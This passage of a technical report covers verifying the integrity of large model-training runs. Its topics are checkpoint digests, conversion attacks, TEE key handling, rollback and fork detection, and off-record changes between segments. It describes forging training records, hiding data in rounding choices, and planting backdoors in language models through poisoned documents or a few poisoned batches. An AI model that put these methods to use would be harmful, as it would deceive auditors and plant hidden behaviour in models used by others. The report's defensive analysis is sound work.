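The tree's order also fixes each block's position, so the offset is partly a precaution. It is essential if a block is sent separately from its tree. The format must also specify the order of numbers within each block and of bytes within each number.

Existing digest schemes are similar to this one. *TAO* (2025), a system for checking neural-network computations within a tolerance, sorts the tensors by name and hashes each one's raw bytes, number type, shape and stride (how far apart neighboring values lie in memory). If one machine stores a matrix by rows and another stores it by columns, they would therefore get different digests. TAO also hashes each tensor whole, so a device with only a slice of a tensor couldn't compute its share of the digest.

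*Sentry* offers a digest for each layer as well as one for the whole model. The layer digests help when a conversion changes only part of a model. At step 80,000 of Marin's 32B run, for example, engineers added normalization weights to the attention layers and kept the rest. With a digest for each tensor, a verifier could see that every old tensor was unchanged and only the new ones needed an explanation.

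*INTELLECT-2* (2025) reports a simpler method, used in a reinforcement-learning run spread over many sites. Each machine that generated text downloaded the checkpoint in pieces, reassembled it and compared the SHA-256 digest of the whole file with the one from the training machines. If the digests differed, the machine discarded the checkpoint and tried the next one. This is enough when every machine assembles the same file, but in a large training job no device holds the complete checkpoint.

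A file digest can also fail in the opposite way, by matching when the loaded tensors differ. Safetensors files begin with a list of tensors in JSON, a text format whose rules don't settle what happens if a name appears twice. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) warned that some programs keep the first entry and others the last, so two programs could load different tensors from the same file. The official safetensors software rejects such files. A canonical digest computed from the tensors after loading would reveal the difference.

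Even if the checkpoints match exactly, later training steps may round differently because the order of additions changes with the layout. *CertiSum* (2026) points out that this order also depends on how a program divides work within a single GPU.

### Conversions that change the numbers

Some conversions look like resharding but produce different numbers, or the same numbers in a different form.

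| Conversion | Effect on the values | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| New division among devices | None | Canonical digest |
| Padding added or removed | None outside the filler | Canonical digest that leaves out the filler |
| New names for another framework | None | Canonical digest and a declared list of old and new names |
| Q, K and V joined or separated | None, but the shapes change | Undo the change, then compare digests |
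| 16-bit to 32-bit numbers | Same values, different bytes | Convert back, then compare digests |
| 32-bit to 16-bit numbers | Rounded | Repeat the conversion or trust the converter |
| Averaging separate versions | New values | Repeat it from all versions or trust the converter |

Rounding is the most common case, since developers usually train with 32-bit weights and release 16-bit ones. In bfloat16, a popular 16-bit format, 0.1 and 0.1002 both become about 0.1001. About 65,000 32-bit numbers round to each bfloat16 value, so a verifier can't tell from the released file alone which of them the training run produced. No digest scheme can connect the two versions unless someone reads the original weights.

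If the developer has declared how a conversion rounds values, such as to the nearest value, a verifier who has the original checkpoint can repeat the rounding and expect an exact match. For a conversion that can't be repeated exactly, perhaps because it rounds at random or adds numbers in a varying order, the verifier has to accept small differences or trust the converter.

A tolerance lets a dishonest converter manipulate the weights and still pass verification. Suppose a verifier accepts either of the two bfloat16 values closest to each original weight. The converter can then choose between two values for each weight, which gives it one bit per weight. For a model with 70 billion weights, that comes to 8.75 gigabytes, which is plenty for hiding data and might be enough to alter the model's behavior. Verifiers should therefore use a tolerance only where exact repetition fails.

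A loader may also round values without anyone thinking of it as a conversion. Orbax converts values as it loads them if the outline a user gives it asks for a less precise number type. It can also cut off or pad a tensor to fit a requested shape, and in a special mode it ignores tensors that the outline leaves out. Gaffney and colleagues present these as conveniences, and they are for research, but in an attested run the loader should compute the canonical digest after loading, including number type and shape, and stop if it differs. This check would also have caught Laguna's bug, in which the checkpointing software silently changed the number type of some optimizer values.

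### When the converter is the target

A converter has to open files it didn't create and writes files that others will trust, which can be dangerous. Hugging Face, for example, runs a public service that converts PyTorch models, whose pickle format can run code during loading, into safetensors. Anyone can request a conversion of any public model, and an official bot then proposes adding the new file to the model's page.

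In its 2023 audit, Trail of Bits had already pointed out that the conversion program loaded PyTorch files without restrictions. It recommended adding a warning in the short term and, in the long term, either using PyTorch's restricted loading mode or removing the program. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and Trail of Bits marked the issue as resolved.

The following February, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024) showed that the hosted service was still exposed. The security company's researchers submitted a malicious model, and its code ran inside the service. An attacker could have taken the bot's credentials and used its trusted name to propose altered models to any repository. Using a replica of the service, HiddenLayer also found that such code could stay active and tamper with models that other users converted later.

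HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing and says it did not take the credentials or do more than confirm the flaw. It found no sign of tampering in a widely used Google model to which the bot's file had been added, but it did not rule out that someone had exploited the service earlier. Large companies had accepted the bot's changes, which people rarely questioned. An altered weight file is also hard to spot because nobody can read it by eye.

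By March 2026, Hugging Face's conversion code loaded PyTorch files in restricted mode. It also read each new file back and compared every tensor with the one it had loaded. This catches bugs but offers little protection against an attack, because the comparison runs in the same program that opened the suspect file. HiddenLayer's researchers had already disabled a separate file-size check from inside the converter.

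INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let a model file run commands even in restricted mode. PyTorch fixed it in version 2.6.0. In December 2025, Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Hugging Face Transformers SEW convert_config Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described a conversion function, separate from the hosted service, that could run an attacker's code if someone converted a malicious checkpoint. The vendor had rejected the report a month earlier.

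Attesting the converter would not have prevented these attacks, because the harm came from a file that the correct program opened. If the converter also holds the key that signs its record, malicious code inside it can sign any record.

To convert checkpoints more safely, a training job should check the old checkpoint's digest before the converter opens any file, then run the converter in a fresh environment with no signing key or network access. A separate program should read the result and compute its canonical digest. For a plain reshard, that program signs only if the digest equals the old one, so a compromised converter can make the conversion fail but can't get altered weights signed. For a change of precision, the separate program has to repeat the rounding itself before it signs.

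## How do secrets and signing keys survive a restart in confidential computing?

A job needs one key to sign a segment and another to read an encrypted checkpoint. A trusted execution environment (TEE) loses both when it stops. The job therefore has to store its training state, and any key needed after the segment ends, outside the TEE in a form that only a legitimate successor should be able to recover. Confidential computing, the practice of running software in TEEs on machines that other people control, offers several ways to do this, which differ mainly in what happens when the successor runs on a different machine.

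### Sealing to a chip and sealing to a program

Sealing means encrypting data so that only approved code can decrypt it later. In the simplest form, the processor derives the key from a secret in the chip and the identity of the running program:

K = KDF(chip secret, program identity)

A key-derivation function (KDF) always turns the same inputs into the same key. The program encrypts its state with this key and saves the result to an ordinary disk. It can then delete the key, because the same program on the same chip will get the same key after a restart. *MammothDP* (2026) explains that each application gets its own key, which it also uses to authenticate data it has stored elsewhere.

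This scheme fails when a machine is replaced. The new server's processor has a different secret and so derives a different K, even though it runs the same program. In the hypothetical 2,048-chip job, one burned-out processor could make the pieces saved by its server's eight chips permanently unreadable, and the job couldn't resume from that checkpoint.

The alternative is to tie the key to the software alone, so that any genuine chip running the right program can get it. Chips in different servers have no shared secret they could use to derive such a key, so a service outside the training machines has to store it and hand it out.

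The developer also has to decide what identifies the right program. Using the program's exact digest means that even a one-line bug fix locks the new version out of the old data. If the developer's signing key is used instead, every version the developer ever signed can read the data, including versions with known flaws. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes the resulting attack, in which someone reinstalls an outdated program to regain access to data sealed under that version.

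### How a replacement machine gets the key

Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026), in *C8s*, describe a cluster design that releases keys this way. C8s adds confidential virtual machines, TEEs that each protect a whole operating system and its programs, to a cluster run by Kubernetes. It treats Kubernetes' own control software as untrusted, so that software can stop a job but can't read its data. For a training job that loses a server, the procedure would be as follows:

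1. The replacement boots and creates a temporary key pair in protected memory.
2. It requests an attestation report that includes a digest of the public key and a random number from C8s's certificate service.
3. The certificate service checks the report's signature and random number, that the software is on an allow-list and that the firmware is recent enough.
4. It also checks that the policy allows this training program, on this machine software, to have this particular secret.
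5. A key store run by the secret's owner checks the attestation again and encrypts the checkpoint key with the replacement's public key.
6. The replacement decrypts the checkpoint key inside protected memory and loads its part of the checkpoint.

Without the digest in step 2, the operator could send a genuine report with a public key of its own and receive the checkpoint key.

The exchange should add little time to a restart. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) reports an average of 1.16 seconds to attest a virtual machine and its GPU, plus about 0.015 seconds for the application. The verifier in that test ran on the same server and skipped some checks, so a production system would probably take longer, but restarting a large job already takes minutes.

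Attesting only the virtual machine can leave its data exposed. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and read its data. Their system releases keys only to an attested application and disables memory dumps in the surrounding operating system.

In C8s, a replacement machine must pass the same checks as the original machines, and nobody has to prove that another machine failed. This is convenient when a server fails at night, but it also means that enough extra machines could pass the checks to run a second copy of the job.

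The certificate service has its own signing key, which survives a restart because two copies of the service hold it. The first copy of the service generates the key inside its TEE. When another copy starts, it attests to a running one, which encrypts the key for it. If every copy stops at once, the key is lost, and a person has to attest a new service by hand. Until that happens, no replacement machine can join, and running machines keep working only until their certificates expire, after a few hours.

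### One key for the run or one for each segment

The simplest arrangement is to use one signing key for the whole run, which the key service releases to the coordinator after every break. A verifier then needs only one public key. But by the end of the 77-day job, about 46 successive coordinators will have held the private key, perhaps on different machines and with different software, and a flaw in any of them exposes the key that signs every segment.

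With a fresh key for each segment, no signing key has to survive on the training machines. The coordinator creates a key pair at the start of segment *i*, and a run identity, a long-term key kept outside the cluster, endorses the public half:

Eᵢ = Sign_run(run, segment *i*, attempt, public keyᵢ, starting state, digest of the attestation reports)

The coordinator signs the segment statement with its own key and then erases the private half. A verifier checks the run identity's signature on Eᵢ, then uses the public key in Eᵢ to check the signature on the segment statement. This makes 92 signatures for 46 segments, which is still trivial work.

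Someone who steals the key for segment 20 can forge statements for that segment only. Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* applies the same idea to every step with one-use keys. The run identity becomes the main target because it has to be available at every break. A thief could use it to endorse false segments, but not to decrypt checkpoints if the job uses separate keys for encryption.

I think the fresh keys are worth the extra signature. C8s already works much like this, with short-lived certificates for keys that each machine generates itself. A machine must attest again to renew its certificate, so one whose software is no longer on the allow-list drops out within hours.

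### What a new driver or a smaller cluster does to the policy

If engineers install a new driver while the job is stopped, the machine's measurement changes, and the key service won't release the checkpoint key until someone adds the new measurement to the policy. Anyone who can change the policy can also approve a program that copies the weights out, so a policy change is as sensitive as the key itself. The run's record should include who approved each change and from which segment it applied.

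In C8s, the operator signs the allow-list, and the certificate service shows outsiders only the current list and the previous one. An operator could approve a doctored image, use it for one segment of the training run, and then update the list twice so that the service no longer shows the approval. Asad and colleagues leave a full public history of the list to future work.

Leaving the old measurement on the list lets an attacker boot the old driver and exploit whatever the update fixed, but removing it immediately prevents servers that haven't updated yet from rejoining. A short overlap with a fixed end date is a reasonable compromise.

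C8s can avoid some of these changes by measuring a customer's public key instead of a list of program digests. The machine then accepts any program the customer has signed, and the machine's measurement stays the same after an update. But the measurement no longer identifies the training program, so the segment statement has to include the program's digest.

Changing the number of machines is a different problem because each attestation report describes only one machine. In the 100,000-step example, the job shrank from 128 servers to 96. If the measured configuration includes the number of servers, all 96 have new measurements, which the policy must accept. If it doesn't, the reports look the same as before and don't show that the job shrank. It is better to leave the count out of the measurement, set an allowed range in the policy, and record every participating machine in the run identity's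 endorsement.

### Last week's checkpoint

Encrypting a checkpoint doesn't prevent a stale-state attack. An operator could stop a job on Friday and restart it from the previous Friday's encrypted checkpoint. The new machines run the approved program, so they receive the key, and the checkpoint decrypts without error because nobody has changed it since the TEE encrypted it.

The damage from restoring an old state depends on what the job keeps in it. *MammothDP* gives the example of a TEE that answers questions about private data and keeps a budget for how much it may reveal. The operator can ask a question, restore the state saved before that question and ask another, so the budget never runs out. Angel, Basu and colleagues, in *Nimble*, describe the same attack on a limit on PIN guesses.

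A training job could store similar limits. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) presents a TEE that checks randomly chosen training steps for cheating. If it finds any, it stops and can record a failure flag in its sealed state so that it won't certify the run later. The paper includes the flag only for systems that protect against stale state, because an operator could otherwise restore the state from before the flag was set. A count of failed attempts, the remedy discussed earlier for restarts that carry no penalty, needs the same protection if the TEE keeps the count.

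*Chimera* (2026) defines state continuity as resuming after an interruption in the same state as before, and notes that TEEs still don't guarantee it. C8s detects replayed data in a running machine's memory, but its design describes no check that a file from storage is the newest version.

### Two jobs from one checkpoint

An operator can also restore the latest checkpoint twice, on two sets of machines. Both copies start from an up-to-date state and run the same approved software, so checking software versions doesn't reveal the duplication.

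Nimble, a service that keeps an append-only list of an application's states, detects the second copy when it tries to save. Each new entry includes its expected position in the list. If both copies start from entry 12, both try to write entry 13, and the service accepts one and rejects the other. By then the rejected copy has trained for up to a full save interval, but its weights are still in protected memory, and a well-designed program would stop without releasing them.

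It's better to prevent the second copy from starting. Schambach and colleagues' attestation service marks a virtual machine as attested when issuing a signing key, so that only one instance can hold that identity. A training job would need the same rule for each worker position. For example, only one instance of worker 17 could exist in attempt 9.

*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) uses leases, which are permissions to run that expire unless the program renews them. With a two-minute lease, the key service may have to wait up to two minutes after a crash before it can safely start a replacement. If the lease service is unreachable for more than two minutes, healthy machines have to stop too.

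### Remembering which state is the latest

To detect a stale state, the job needs a reliable record, outside the operator's control, of which state is the latest. The traditional choice is a monotonic counter, a number that hardware can increase but never decrease. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The system combines the digests of all parts of the state into one, adds the counter value and signs the result. On loading, it accepts a state only if the signed counter value equals the current one. If last week's checkpoint has the value 311 and the counter is now at 616, the job refuses to load it.

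Slow hardware counters are a serious limit for a database, but they matter little for a training job that increments the counter only when it saves. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) measured 60 milliseconds per increment on Intel's SGX, and *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) reported 13 increments a second. A job that saves every 33 minutes for 77 days needs only about 3,400 increments. *CRISP* (2024) describes the counters in trusted platform modules, separate security chips found in many servers, as both slow and short-lived. Wear matters more if the job counts every 20-second step, which would take about 330,000 increments.

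The greater difficulty for a training job is that the counter belongs to one machine and is lost when that machine fails. Burke and colleagues add that Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV, which protect whole virtual machines, have no built-in counters, unlike early versions of SGX. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a way to move the counter's value along with the workload. If the old counter is at 616 and the new one starts at zero, the program adds 616 to every reading. This works for planned moves but not for crashes, because the old machine has to send its value.

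*ROTE* (2017) spreads the memory over several machines, whose TEEs keep track of one another's state. An attacker can break the protection only by resetting all of them. This scheme is faster than writing to local permanent memory, but a power failure or a single operator who runs every machine can restart them all, so the machines should be in different places and run by different operators.

Parno, Lorch and colleagues describe *Memoir* as the first system to fully ensure state continuity. It reduces wear on permanent memory by writing to it only during uncommon operations. A training job could similarly write to this memory only when it saves a checkpoint.

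Nimble combines replication with a log. The job uploads its checkpoint to ordinary storage and sends only the digest to Nimble. Several small programs called endorsers, running in TEEs, each store the log's latest entry. When the job restarts, it sends a random number, and a majority of endorsers must sign that number together with the latest entry, so the operator can't reuse an old answer. Angel and colleagues measured about 3 milliseconds per request with data in memory and 30 milliseconds for writes to Microsoft's Azure storage. Both delays are negligible for a checkpoint. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) points out that Nimble, unlike ROTE, has a procedure for replacing its own machines, which a service needs to outlast an eleven-week run.

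| Where the latest state is recorded | Measured delay | Main weakness for a training job |
|---|---|---|
| Counter in one machine | About 60 ms on SGX | Lost when the machine fails |
| Memory of several TEEs (ROTE) | Faster than local permanent memory | One operator may be able to reset them all |
| Replicated list (Nimble) | 3 to 30 ms | Another service to run and trust |

A crash during a save needs care with any of these. Suppose the job uploads state 617 and crashes before it can record the digest. With Nimble, the restarted job finds a signed state one ahead of the last on the list and records its digest. This is harmless if repeating the work always gives the same state. But training may round differently each time, so an operator could hide the uploaded file, make the job repeat the segment, crash it again, and collect several valid versions of state 617 to choose from.

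Burke and colleagues avoid this with a rule from an earlier system, Ariadne. After every crash the counter goes up by two, for example from 616 to 618, which invalidates every version prepared for 617. The job loses at most one save interval. I would choose this stricter rule for training, since the loss is small and the operator cannot choose between states.

The key service can also keep track of the latest saved state. PALÆMON, the system described in *Trust Management as a Service*, receives a digest of an application's files every time the application closes or synchronizes them. A training coordinator could send its manifest's digest in the same way, then receive the latest digest along with the key after an interruption. Only the key service's own state would then need a hardware counter.

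Deleting old keys is a cruder defence. If the service destroys last week's key, no one can restore last week's checkpoint, including engineers who need it after a loss spike.

### Going back on purpose

A counter that refuses every old state would also refuse an honest training rollback. REBOUND, Burke and colleagues' system, solves this by recording a rollback as a step forward. In the 100,000-step example, the checkpoint from step 60,000 is version 6 and the one from step 70,000 is version 7. To return to step 60,000, REBOUND does the following:

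1. An engineer requests version 6 and gives a reason.
2. A trusted program, the reference monitor, checks that the engineer may do this and that version 6 is in the current history.
3. It adds version 8, which has the same digest as version 6 and a pointer back to it.
4. It signs the new history with the counter at 8, and the job loads the checkpoint.

An operator who secretly supplies version 6 provides the same weights, but the job refuses them because their signed counter value is 6 and the counter is at 7. A verifier can therefore distinguish the two events.

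The signature covers the whole history and the log of decisions as well as the current state. Otherwise an attacker could show the engineer an outdated list of checkpoints, whose old signature is still valid, and trick them into choosing one the project has since withdrawn. REBOUND withdraws a version by adding a marker that bars its use, and it keeps the old entry. A laboratory could withdraw a checkpoint trained on leaked test questions this way.

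An authorized engineer can still order a harmful rollback, but can't hide it. The key service could enforce the same rule by releasing the key for an old checkpoint only if the history has a matching entry.

In tests on software releases, REBOUND added less than a second to simple builds and under 5% to complex ones. Training checkpoints are much larger, but the monitor handles only digests, so the extra overhead should come mainly from hashing. Burke and colleagues do not specify what to do when several stored states are plausible after a crash, so operators of a large job would need to decide this in advance.

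None of this restores a missing file. *Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes systems that only detect stale data from those that also keep a backup. An operator who deletes version 7 can force the job back to version 6, although the history will show the rollback.

### What GPUs protect in 2026

All of this assumes that the training runs in a TEE, including the part on the GPUs. Ge and colleagues write that only the newest platforms, such as Nvidia's Blackwell B200, fully support TEEs across processors and GPUs. The older H100 and H200 have a confidential mode but pass data through encrypted buffers, which slows training considerably. The V100 and A100 have no TEE support.

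In its confidential mode, the B200 protects data in GPU memory and encrypts traffic to the main processor and to other GPUs in the same server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares identical jobs with this mode on and off. Schambach and colleagues did a similar test on the H200.

| Work | Hardware | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, 8-billion-weight model | One H200 | 35–63% in throughput |
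| Inference, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% |
| Inference, software adapted to confidential mode | One B200 | Typically about 1% or less |
| Inference, 229-billion-weight model | Eight B200s | About 3% |
| Training, 43-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model | Eight B200s | 11% |
| Training, 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit | Eight B200s | 13% |
| Training, the same model, 8-bit | Eight B200s | 24% |

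Inference (running a finished model) can have almost no overhead with the right software. Training has more because GPUs exchange so much data at every step, and the hardware has to encrypt all of it. An overhead of 11% to 13% would add 8 to 10 days to the 77-day job.

Asad and Grunseid's company, Confidential.ai, develops C8s, and these figures come from one server. A large job would probably have more overhead, because a GPU in confidential mode can't send data directly to a network card. Traffic between servers must instead pass through the main processors over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per GPU.

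By a rough estimate, the 2,048-chip job would spend far more time transferring gradients than copying out checkpoints. Each chip's piece of the checkpoint is 410 megabytes, which takes 0.04 seconds to copy out. Each chip also holds gradients for about 2.2 billion weights, or 4.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Combining them across copies of the model typically means sending about twice that amount. This would take nearly a second in each direction at every step, and would slow training unless the job can overlap it with computation. None of these studies measured training across servers, or how long a confidential machine takes to start after a failure.

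The recovery methods described earlier also need changes. PyTorch doesn't encrypt transfers between machines, so a confidential job has to encrypt them to protect the training state once it leaves the TEE. In confidential mode, Nvidia disables its tools for timing and profiling GPU programs to prevent leaks, which may make faulty chips harder to find.

For older GPUs, Ge and colleagues keep the trainable weights and optimizer state in the main processor's TEE and let ordinary GPUs compute the gradients. The TEE recomputes a random sample of steps. Fine-tuning language models with added privacy noise took 4.4% to 14.9% longer with this method, and eight to nine times as long when everything ran in the processor's TEE. The data and weights remain visible on the GPUs, so the method protects the record of training but does not hide them from the operator.

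### Attacks on the hardware

TEEs are much weaker against someone who can open the server. Asad and colleagues cite BadRAM (2024), Battering RAM (2025) and TEE.Fail (2025) as evidence that current designs are vulnerable to people with physical access to running machines. The two 2025 attacks use an interposer, a device placed between the processor and its memory modules. Angel and colleagues explain that designers of modern TEEs gave up some protection against memory tampering to make them faster. Schambach and colleagues nevertheless list physical memory probing among the attacks their system withstands, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

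C8s leaves physical attacks out of scope. It assumes that the company housing the machines might misuse its control of the software but won't tamper with the hardware. That assumption may be reasonable for a large cloud provider, whose customers would leave if it were caught tampering. It is a poor assumption for a laboratory that trains on its own cluster and has to convince an outside inspector, because the laboratory can open its servers at any time.

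The worst outcome would be the theft of an attestation key, which a chip uses to sign its reports. The thief could forge a report that makes an ordinary computer look like a genuine TEE running the approved program. If the key service accepted the report, it would release the checkpoint keys, and the thief could read every old checkpoint encrypted with them. Using a separate encryption key for each segment limits how many checkpoints the thief could read only if the service stops releasing old keys.

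Whether a stolen key casts doubt on finished segments depends on when it was stolen. A thief can backdate a forged report, because a chip's signature doesn't prove the report's date, but can't secretly replace a report that is already in a public log. If nobody knows when the key leaked, even the logged reports from that machine are doubtful.

The chip maker may also revoke the machine's certificate, and a verifier who checks old reports against the current revocation list would then reject honest segments along with forged ones. The job should log each report when its segment begins, with proof that the certificate was valid that day. If one server's key leaks in week six, a verifier can see which segments that server took part in and whether it signed them as coordinator.

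## What can be done to a model off the record between two segments?

Signing keys and counters protect a run's record only from people who don't control it. A developer or operator who controls the record can still change the model between two signed states and either describe the change as ordinary training or omit it.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) considers a developer who wants to hide what a model really trained on. The developer gives an auditor a transcript of the run, made up of the training data in order, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints. Choi and colleagues test four ways of falsifying the transcript: gluing, interpolation, data addition and data subtraction. A developer could also change a model off the record by reordering the data or editing the weights directly.

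### Six kinds of change

| Change | What the record contains | Assumption that lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing in a checkpoint from another run | A segment that ends in the other run's state | The listed training led from the starting state to the ending state |
| Interpolated checkpoints | Several segments with modest changes in the weights | A modest change must come from training |
| Undeclared data | Matching digests and an incomplete data list | The data list is complete |
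| Training that never happened | Data or steps that the job skipped | The job trained on everything listed |
| Reordered data | The right files | The order is harmless, or nobody chose it |
| Direct edit to the weights | Matching digests and no mention of the edit | Only training changes the weights |

Suppose a developer has two runs. Run A used only licensed books, while run B also used pirated ones and produced a better model. The developer presents A's first 20 segments and then continues from one of B's checkpoints. If the statement for segment 20 gives A's real ending state, the digests won't match when segment 21 loads B's checkpoint. The developer therefore names B's checkpoint as the end of segment 20. Every digest now matches, although no training led from that segment's starting state to the ending state the developer named. The released model descends from B, but the record omits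 B's earlier data.

Two separate runs usually have very different weights, so a glued segment contains a suspiciously large jump. Interpolation divides the jump into smaller ones by inventing checkpoints in between. If a weight is 0.2 in run A and 1.0 in run B, three invented checkpoints could give it the values 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The record then contains four changes of 0.2 instead of one of 0.8. This would fool a verifier who looks only at the size of each change.

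In data addition, the job trains on undeclared data as well as everything the developer declared. The extra examples can share batches with the declared ones or have their own batches. The digests of the declared files are still correct, and SLSA requires only a best effort to list the rest.

Data subtraction, the opposite of data addition, means claiming training that did not happen. A laboratory might list a safety dataset that it never used, or exaggerate how much training a model had. Choi and colleagues point out that subtraction can also hide addition. If a laboratory declares 10,000 steps but spends 500 of them on undeclared data, the step count, running time and electricity use all look right.

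*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea of attacking a model through the order of its data. Order matters because the job computes each gradient from weights that previous batches have changed. For example, a single weight might start at 0, with batch A moving it halfway toward 1 and batch B moving it halfway toward −1. With A first, the weight goes to 0.5 and then to −0.25. With B first, it goes to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so the same data produces a result with the opposite sign.

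Shumailov and colleagues reduced an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80% by changing only the order of the batches. Moving images between batches reduced it to 31% or less. They also planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, by selecting unaltered images whose combined gradient resembled that of poisoned ones. When the attacker had access to the model, the trigger worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 99% for a backdoor planted with altered images. When the attacker had no access, it worked 68% of the time.

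Shumailov and colleagues tested only image classifiers and a small classifier of news articles. Reordering whole batches had almost no effect on the news classifier, but moving articles between batches did affect it. These results don't establish that the attack would work on a large language model. But a plain list of data files can't rule out such an attack, because it doesn't record the order in which the data was used.

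Editing a model's weights directly requires no training. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) compares backdoors planted through poisoned data with BadEdit, a method that inserts a backdoor directly into the weights. Such an edit adds nothing to the list of training data, so even a complete list would not reveal it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't detect small edits to the weights.

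### Why a break is convenient but not essential

During a break, the developer has time that no segment statement covers. If each of the 45 or so restarts in the hypothetical 2,048-chip job took ten minutes, this uncovered time would total about 7.5 hours. The developer could also hide other work in the time attributed to steps repeated after a crash, because a verifier has little evidence besides the developer's logs of what the chips were computing.

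Odd measurements after a break can also have innocent causes. A new batch size or different chips can shift the loss or the rounding, so a verifier has to accept some differences, and an undeclared change to the model could be small enough to pass as one of them.

However, if the job saves one state and loads another, the two digests reveal the change. A dishonest signer can avoid this by signing the altered state as the segment's true final state, as in the gluing example. Even perfect protection of the gap therefore doesn't prevent off-record training, which can happen within a recorded segment.

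For the same reason, a developer could alter a run that never stopped. The developer would then have to account for the missing time in some other way, such as reporting slower steps or leaving out some of the declared training. A TEE that runs the training program and computes the digests makes this harder, if it also checks the data.

### The proof-of-learning debate

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that a developer could use saved checkpoints to prove that it had trained a model. They wanted to settle disputes over stolen models and to check work done by outside machines. The developer keeps checkpoints, the order of the data, signatures of the data and the training settings. A verifier then does the following:

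1. It loads the checkpoint from step *t*.
2. It repeats the next *k* steps with the listed data.
3. It measures the distance between the resulting weights and the developer's checkpoint from step *t* + *k*.
4. It accepts the stretch if the distance is below a threshold, δ.

The threshold allows for differences in rounding between machines. The verifier can save computation by checking only the largest changes in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected forged proofs to contain unusually large changes.

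"Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice" argues that forging a proof would take at least as much computation as honest training. A thief who has only the final weights would need to invent a training history that leads to them, and working backward through gradient descent takes at least as much computation as going forward. The paper supports this argument with experiments but doesn't prove that every kind of forgery requires that much computation.

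Zhang and colleagues soon published forgeries that took less computation. Several of the original researchers then examined both sides' claims in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). One of Zhang's attacks was meant to create artificial data that would move the model to the stolen weights in a single jump. Neither team got it to work. Fang and colleagues suggest that the data offers too little control, since an image in one test dataset has 3,072 numbers, while the network has about 270,000 weights.

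Zhang's other attack used interpolated checkpoints spaced less than δ apart. In one experiment, the verifier checked stretches of 100 steps and tolerated a difference of 10%. Fang and colleagues found that the attack failed when they reduced both numbers tenfold. They also objected that the verifier, not the attacker, should choose these settings.

But they agreed that proof-of-learning was insecure, and they presented forgeries of their own that cost less and worked across different settings. They trace the problem to three causes:

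- **Noise.** Nobody can predict exactly how rounding differences affect training, so nobody knows how to set a threshold that accepts all honest work and leaves a forger as little room as possible.
- **Partial checking.** A forger who knows how the verifier selects stretches can steer it toward the ones that will pass.
- **Precedence.** Nobody has proved that having the final weights doesn't make it cheaper to invent a valid history. This is a gap in the theory, and Fang and colleagues did not find a practical attack that exploits it.

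They conclude that a provably secure version would require a better understanding of how deep learning works. Noise is the cause that matters most when a run is interrupted, because a change of hardware may force the verifier to use a looser threshold.

How much computing a forgery takes matters less here. Jia and colleagues were worried about a thief who wants to avoid the work of training, whereas a dishonest developer may have done all the declared work and be hiding a little more. The developer also has the intermediate checkpoints and random seeds, which the thief lacks. Choi and colleagues therefore want a protocol to withstand any adversary with a feasible amount of computing, even one that uses more on the forgery than on the original training.

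One defence against reordering is to derive the random seed from the digests of all the training data. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces an unrelated order, so the developer can't design examples for a particular moment in training. Rollbacks weaken this defence if engineers can choose which batches to skip, because each choice changes the order. Declaring the rule for skipping batches in advance would remove that choice.

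Even with this defence, Choi and colleagues accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the real one in only a few examples. How serious this is depends on what a few examples can do to the model.

### How much can a short undeclared segment do?

Some backdoors can be planted with very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were also trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

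250 documents averaging 1,680 tokens each contain 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The attack's success depended on the number of documents and hardly on their share of the data, so a longer run with more clean data is not a defence by itself.

These documents were spread randomly through training, as they might be if an outsider had planted them on the web. An undeclared segment would concentrate them. Another experiment by Souly and colleagues comes closer to that case. It used Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They took checkpoints from three points in its original run of 143,000 steps, restored the optimizer state and trained on up to ten batches in which every example was poisoned. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German after a trigger.

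Four poisoned batches were enough to give the backdoor a high success rate at all three checkpoints. At the 20 seconds per step assumed earlier for a large job, four steps would take 80 seconds, which is easy to hide in a restart. A model that had five poisoned steps followed by 995 clean ones scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. The backdoor weakened slowly during the clean steps but didn't disappear.

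Concentrating the poison seems to make it less efficient. Four batches contain 4,096 examples, about 16 times the 250 documents in the other experiment, though the two backdoors differ. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. If so, a single step on all 250 documents probably wouldn't be enough, even though they would fit into a fifth of one Pythia batch.

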